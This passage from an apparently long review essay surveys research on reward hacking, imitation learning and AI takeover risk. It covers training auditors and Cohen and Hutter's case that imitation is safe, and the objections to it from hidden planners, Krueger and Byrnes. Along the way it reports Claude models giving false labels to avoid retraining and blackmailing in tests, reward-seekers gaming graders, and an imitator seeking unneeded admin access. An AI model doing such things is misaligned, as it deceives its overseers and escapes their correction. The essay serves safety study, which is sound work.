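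The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and say which was better, a reward that was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The trained auditor, a small Claude model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. But the researchers could tell when an accusation was false because they had planted the behaviours themselves, and a reward is harder to repair when no one knows the right answer.

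Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that some flaws will remain. It tentatively proposes that developers choose in advance what should motivate a model if it learns to reward-hack, steering it towards a harmless desire for reward rather than something like a long-term desire for power.

### More varied environments

Another response is to train in more varied environments, so that a shortcut that works in one fails in others. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right. Putting the coin in different places would have shown that running right wasn't the goal.

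Variety can't expose reward-seeking in the same way. An agent that works out what the grader rewards will go to the coin wherever it is, and if the grader is wrong somewhere, that agent will score better than one that does what the designers meant. Variety may even favour reward-seeking. If a developer divides 10,000 attempts evenly among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practised in only 100 attempts, while studying the grader can raise the score in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. The framework from Apollo Research likewise predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Neither establishes how much variety this would take in a real model. Varied training is still a good remedy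 for coverage gaps, which are a different problem.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Developers can also reward good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), using realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that this improved results on several alignment tests beyond the training data.

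Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with their own data on an open model with 20 billion parameters. After 100 training steps, or about 51,000 attempts, the model behaved better in fields it hadn't trained on, on separate alignment tests, and when prompts told it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

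This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve conduct, and goes further than Anthropic's finding that good conduct can survive such training. It is still unclear whether the models learned to be truthful or learned that graders reward truthfulness, since either would raise their scores. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two. If a model trained like this stays truthful after reading thousands of documents saying that its grader now rewards something else, its truthfulness probably doesn't depend on the grader.

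## Arguments about whether imitating humans stays safe as AI grows more capable

An AI that only copied people would not be trying to score well with an evaluator, and some researchers think this makes imitation a safe route to very capable AI. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the simplest case for this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die, so an AI that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human. Because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they argue that anyone who expects imitation learning to end in extinction has to justify each step by which that would happen.

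The claim covers extinction and nothing smaller. A faithful imitation of people would commit fraud about as often as people do.

It also covers only systems that learn purely by imitating humans. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning a real threat, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without heavily burdening imitators. Leading language models don't fit neatly into either category. Cohen and colleagues described them in 2024 as reinforcement-learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive model. A smaller model fine-tuned on such a model's transcripts imitates another model, not a human. Højmark and colleagues showed that imitation can pass on a tendency to please the grader, so a regulator would have to consider who or what provided the demonstrations as well as how the model learned.

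### Hidden planners and fictional villains

One of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer adapts an argument that Hubinger and others published in 2019. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner would detect that the network was in training and predict that any departure from human behaviour would change its parameters, so it would make the network imitate people perfectly. Once the network was in use, the planner would pursue that goal. On the training data, this network would be as accurate as one that only imitates people.

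Cohen and Hutter first reply that nothing in training would give the planner these beliefs. The planner exists only because it helps to predict the next human action, which it can do without representing that the world continues after the prediction. Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the planner. Some other part of the network has to compute what a human would do, and the planner only approves the answer every time. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training would reuse the planner's parameters to improve predictions. They compare this to a network that learns to recognize both pictures and music and then trains only on pictures, which would gradually lose its ability to recognize music. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because in some designs the planner and the imitator could share parameters.

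The first reply is weaker for language models than for a model that imitates driving, for example. Language models' training text includes descriptions of how developers train them, and representing that process helps a model predict the text. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, some Claude models gave false labels more often when told that truthful labels would train away behaviour the models approved of. Those models had also been through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't refute a claim about pure imitators, but it does show that a language model can reason about the effects of training and act on its conclusions.

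Another objection comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. An imitator of human text might infer from its own recent output that it is writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a takeover in fiction but can't write the messages and commands that would achieve one, so a good imitation of that author couldn't write them either.

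This protects against takeover, but not against harms that an ordinary person could commit, such as blackmail. Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests, and Anthropic suspects they misbehaved because they fell back on stories about badly behaved AIs.

### Good on average, poor in unfamiliar states

All of this assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. Training tests this only in situations the demonstrators encountered, and there are no recordings of a person with total control over humanity.

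Even so, an imitator that behaves badly in unfamiliar states is unlikely to take over the world by accident. A takeover would require a long series of well-chosen actions against people trying to prevent it, whereas compounding errors mostly produce poor choices. When agents went wrong in the experiments on long tasks, they repeated commands, lost count or held on to unsuitable shares. Ordinary compounding errors therefore do little to weaken the argument about extinction. The argument would fail if an error changed the imitator's aims but left its ability to plan intact. Smaller disasters can happen without that combination, since a single bad command can wipe a database.

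In the earlier example based on Cohen and colleagues' theorem, an ideal imitator facing an unprecedented event switched to maximizing reward with a probability of at least about one in a billion. That is negligible for one imitator facing one such event, but if copies of it faced ten billion such events, about ten or more would switch. The example is a reason to consider the number of copies when judging the risk, but it isn't a forecast, because real networks aren't ideal imitators and a copy that switched could only carry out plans within its abilities.

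An AI that faithfully imitates a population also imitates its rare members. If one person in a million would do serious harm given the chance, then among a hundred million copies of the AI, about a hundred would too. Society copes with such people now, but the copies would work at the speed of software.

### Copying a planner slightly wrong

David Krueger suggested in 2019 why an imitator's aims might change while its planning stayed intact. People's actions come partly from planning, so a system that imitates them well will probably learn some planning procedure, but not exactly theirs. If a person plans only a limited way ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, the system may learn to plan without that limit. It could then have reasons to gather resources and avoid interference, which help with almost any long-term goal.

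Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one, and the best way to make sure of X might be to take control of everything. They reply that the data would correct this mistake, because even a person who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from a planner that would take over the world to be sure of finishing it. A model that acted like a human in most contexts and like a perfect optimizer in a few would be needlessly complicated. If a small change would make the model fit the data better, training should find it.

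That works when the recordings include situations where the two planners would act differently. Suppose an engineer can spend 20 hours obtaining administrator access that would save one hour on every later day of a task. The engineer values an hour saved d days from now at 0.9ᵈ hours, but the imitator has learned to value it at 0.99ᵈ hours. Each chooses the option it values more.

| Days left in the task | Value of the access to the engineer | Value under the imitator's rule | Who spends the 20 hours |
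|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 hours | 9.5 hours | Neither |
| 30 | 8.6 hours | 25.8 hours | The imitator |

Recordings of this choice in tasks of up to ten days would show no difference between the two, so training would have nothing to correct. On a 30-day task, the imitator would seek access that the engineer would not. This is a coverage gap that longer demonstrations would close, and applying for unnecessary permissions is far less serious than taking over the world. But this is the kind of mistake Krueger worried about, and it appears only on tasks longer than the recorded ones.

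In a related argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2023 that anything that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to work that out. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside an imitator is only a set of values in memory. If the imitator simulates someone planning to have computers manufactured, nobody sends the emails in that plan. In a software agent, the surrounding program does carry out the commands the model writes, but those commands are still the model's prediction of what a person would do. A good imitator's plans should therefore be no more dangerous than a person's.

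### When exact copying is impossible

Some systems couldn't copy a person exactly even with unlimited data. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He sees the appeal, because such a system wouldn't devise an elaborate plot unless its user would. He also thinks several obvious problems have solutions. For instance, if people are too clumsy to control a robot by hand, the copycat could learn from a person who has another AI's help with the basic movements.

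He illustrates his main objection with an example about stacking blocks. A person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person fails in 5% of trials and never stacks slowly, so a robot that always fails matches the person 5% of the time, while one that always stacks slowly never does. Always failing gives a KL divergence from the person of about 3 nats, and stacking slowly even occasionally makes it infinite. If a finished stack earns a reward of 1, the failing robot has a regret of 0.95, whereas a slow robot that always succeeded would earn 0.05 more than the person on average.

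This is misspecification and, as in the coin-flipping example, the training objective determines which imperfect candidate is selected. The same could happen with a language model. Suppose an engineer's transcripts contain correct cost estimates that the engineer worked out on paper. A model that can't do the sum in one step can still imitate the estimate's confident tone. The developer would prefer that the model write out a page of slow arithmetic, but no transcript contains one.

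Christiano concludes that a real copycat wouldn't be guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that the user wouldn't even want that guarantee. He therefore falls back on maximization, where the system picks the highest-scoring action. The score could be a reward inferred from the demonstrations, or a person's rating of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Either would favour the slow robot. He calls maximization a sensible response and the only one that anyone really understands.

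He remains wary of this approach and thinks direct imitation is worth trying to repair. Direct imitation was attractive because it ruled out strange and elaborate plans, but a maximizer will adopt any plan that scores well, even if the score is wrong, as it was for the backup checks the forgetful engineer skipped.

The robot that always fails is useless, which helps explain why developers would move beyond pure imitation. But it is also harmless, so it doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter's argument.

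Another reason to go beyond pure imitation is that developers want systems that outperform people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the usual view that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it imitates. It suggests that a model could do more if asked to predict people who don't exist yet but might under stated conditions, though never more than some conceivable human could do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious reward-maximizing agent partly because it could plausibly do much better than its human mentor. The general argument that it could do better is informal, and the proof covers only a toy case.

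### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) accepts that imitation is fairly safe but draws a much bleaker conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that random actions almost never produce a successful company or a new science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He sees only two ways that work in practice: copying what skilled humans do, or searching for actions that bring about a desired result, which he calls consequentialism.

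AIs that imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But Byrnes expects an AI that searches for ways to get results to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, which he thinks nobody has done yet. For example, a reward for making someone happy favours drugging them if that works best, and a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that are detected.

Byrnes sees two possibilities. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human data, and developers will eventually build another kind of AI that can. If someone does take language models far beyond human data, it will be by adding the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, he expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default.

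Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* attributes nearly all of today's AI abilities to pretraining. It illustrates this with partly made-up probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of some difficult theorem. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training and 0.1% after pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability. But users would mostly notice the last eight, which raise the success rate from one in a thousand to almost one in three.

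### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes's premise faced a hard test in the months after he wrote. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI has become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

By October, OpenAI had released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these solutions were complete and only 21% were counterexamples, so most were general proofs. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which rules out a search by thousands of agents at once.

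Language models have written proofs that no one had written before, so they have clearly gone beyond the answers in their training data. It is less clear whether they have gone beyond the ideas in it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use one of his favourite tricks. He calls those solutions deeply creative, and he also remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. Finding an unexpected use for a known trick is therefore a large part of how people do mathematics, and imitation may have taught the models to do it.

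These models were also trained by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how far imitation alone would have got. The results count against the idea that language models can take only small steps beyond human work, but they fit the second half of the dilemma, in which the extra capability comes from optimization. When a commenter asked Byrnes what would make him doubt his view, he said he might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the pretrained model had almost no chance of producing (such as one in 10¹⁰⁰), even with very clever sampling, and the model still wasn't ruthless. To apply that test, someone would have to give the pretrained versions of these models the same problems.

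Byrnes also sets a higher standard for superintelligence than solving problems that people have posed. His test is whether millions of language models, sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, would develop whole new sciences. He expects them to produce nonsense, because models that trained on whatever seemed right to them would learn their own mistakes and build on them.

Errors in knowledge can compound when new results depend on earlier ones. Suppose that 1% of new arguments contain a mistake, and that each result depends on ten results from the generation before. Then 99% of results are sound in the first generation, 90% in the second, 33% in the third, and about one in 70,000 in the fourth.

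Mathematics can avoid this because a computer can check proofs. Leech and colleagues note that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that allows such checking. A new theory of management or medicine can't be checked this way, so its supporters have to try it and see what happens. Byrnes thinks any such test amounts to an objective, and that training a model on it for long enough will make the model ruthless.

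### Replies from the commenters

Several commenters on the post dispute that an AI must either imitate humans or optimize ruthlessly. They point out that people pursue goals well enough to build a civilization, yet most aren't sociopaths. Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that does the same for an AI. He works on that problem and thinks a solution probably exists.

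Another reply is that a perfect imitator of humans would invent things as humans do, so a model that can't is a poor imitator. Byrnes agrees that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. He doubts that they can learn how the person changes during that month well enough to apply the same process to a subject that doesn't exist yet. His claim is about what models learn from current imitation training, and it leaves open whether they would learn more from recordings of people learning over months or years.

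Commenters also suggest ways of learning that are neither imitation nor ruthless optimization. A model could think for a long time and train on its best conclusions, or it could update on observations it failed to predict. Byrnes expects the first method to fail because mistakes would accumulate.

The most practical reply is that developers can keep training a model's character while it learns. Byrnes expects niceness from pretraining to be diluted as other training accumulates. If later training is 99 times as large as pretraining, pretraining makes up 1% of the total. But if 5% of every later batch teaches good character, that share never falls below 5%. Whether 5% is enough depends on what the rest of the training rewards. Baines and colleagues reversed a model's behaviour by changing 2% of its demonstrations, so the share of training data devoted to character is a poor guide to how much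 it will influence the model.

One commenter adds that deceit is hard to sustain, because someone who exploited friends whenever it seemed safe would soon have fewer friends, and because developers can inspect and test an AI much more thoroughly than people can examine each other. Byrnes thinks that lying tires people emotionally more than intellectually, and that a superintelligent AI would work out what its overseers were looking for.

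### Where the authors disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Byrnes all consider imitating people much safer than long-term optimization. Cohen and Hutter ask how an imitator would behave, while Byrnes is concerned with what developers will build once imitation is no longer enough.

The dispute with Krueger is about how closely an imitator comes to match humans. Cohen and Hutter are right if training corrects every difference that matters, but training can only correct differences that show up in the data. More demonstrations of the same kind won't settle this, because the planners in the administrator example behave the same way in all of them. Someone would have to run the imitator on longer tasks, or with wider access, and compare its behavior with that of people in the same position.

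Whether competence needs optimization depends partly on how a model is trained and partly on how the terms are defined. A model may learn to plan by imitating people who plan, or because rewards select whatever works. Byrnes regards only the second as dangerous by default, while Krueger argues that the first could be dangerous too. The models' mathematical results don't distinguish between these two sources of planning, because the models were trained with both imitation and rewards.

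Experiments already offer some evidence on whether a human-like starting point survives optimization. Good conduct lasted when Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, but not when Khursheed and colleagues' rewarded harmful answers. Good conduct therefore seems to last while the rewards favour it. Byrnes expects rewards for competence to conflict with it sooner or later, because an undetected lie can score at least as well as the truth. His more hopeful commenters expect developers to detect enough of the lies and keep training against them.
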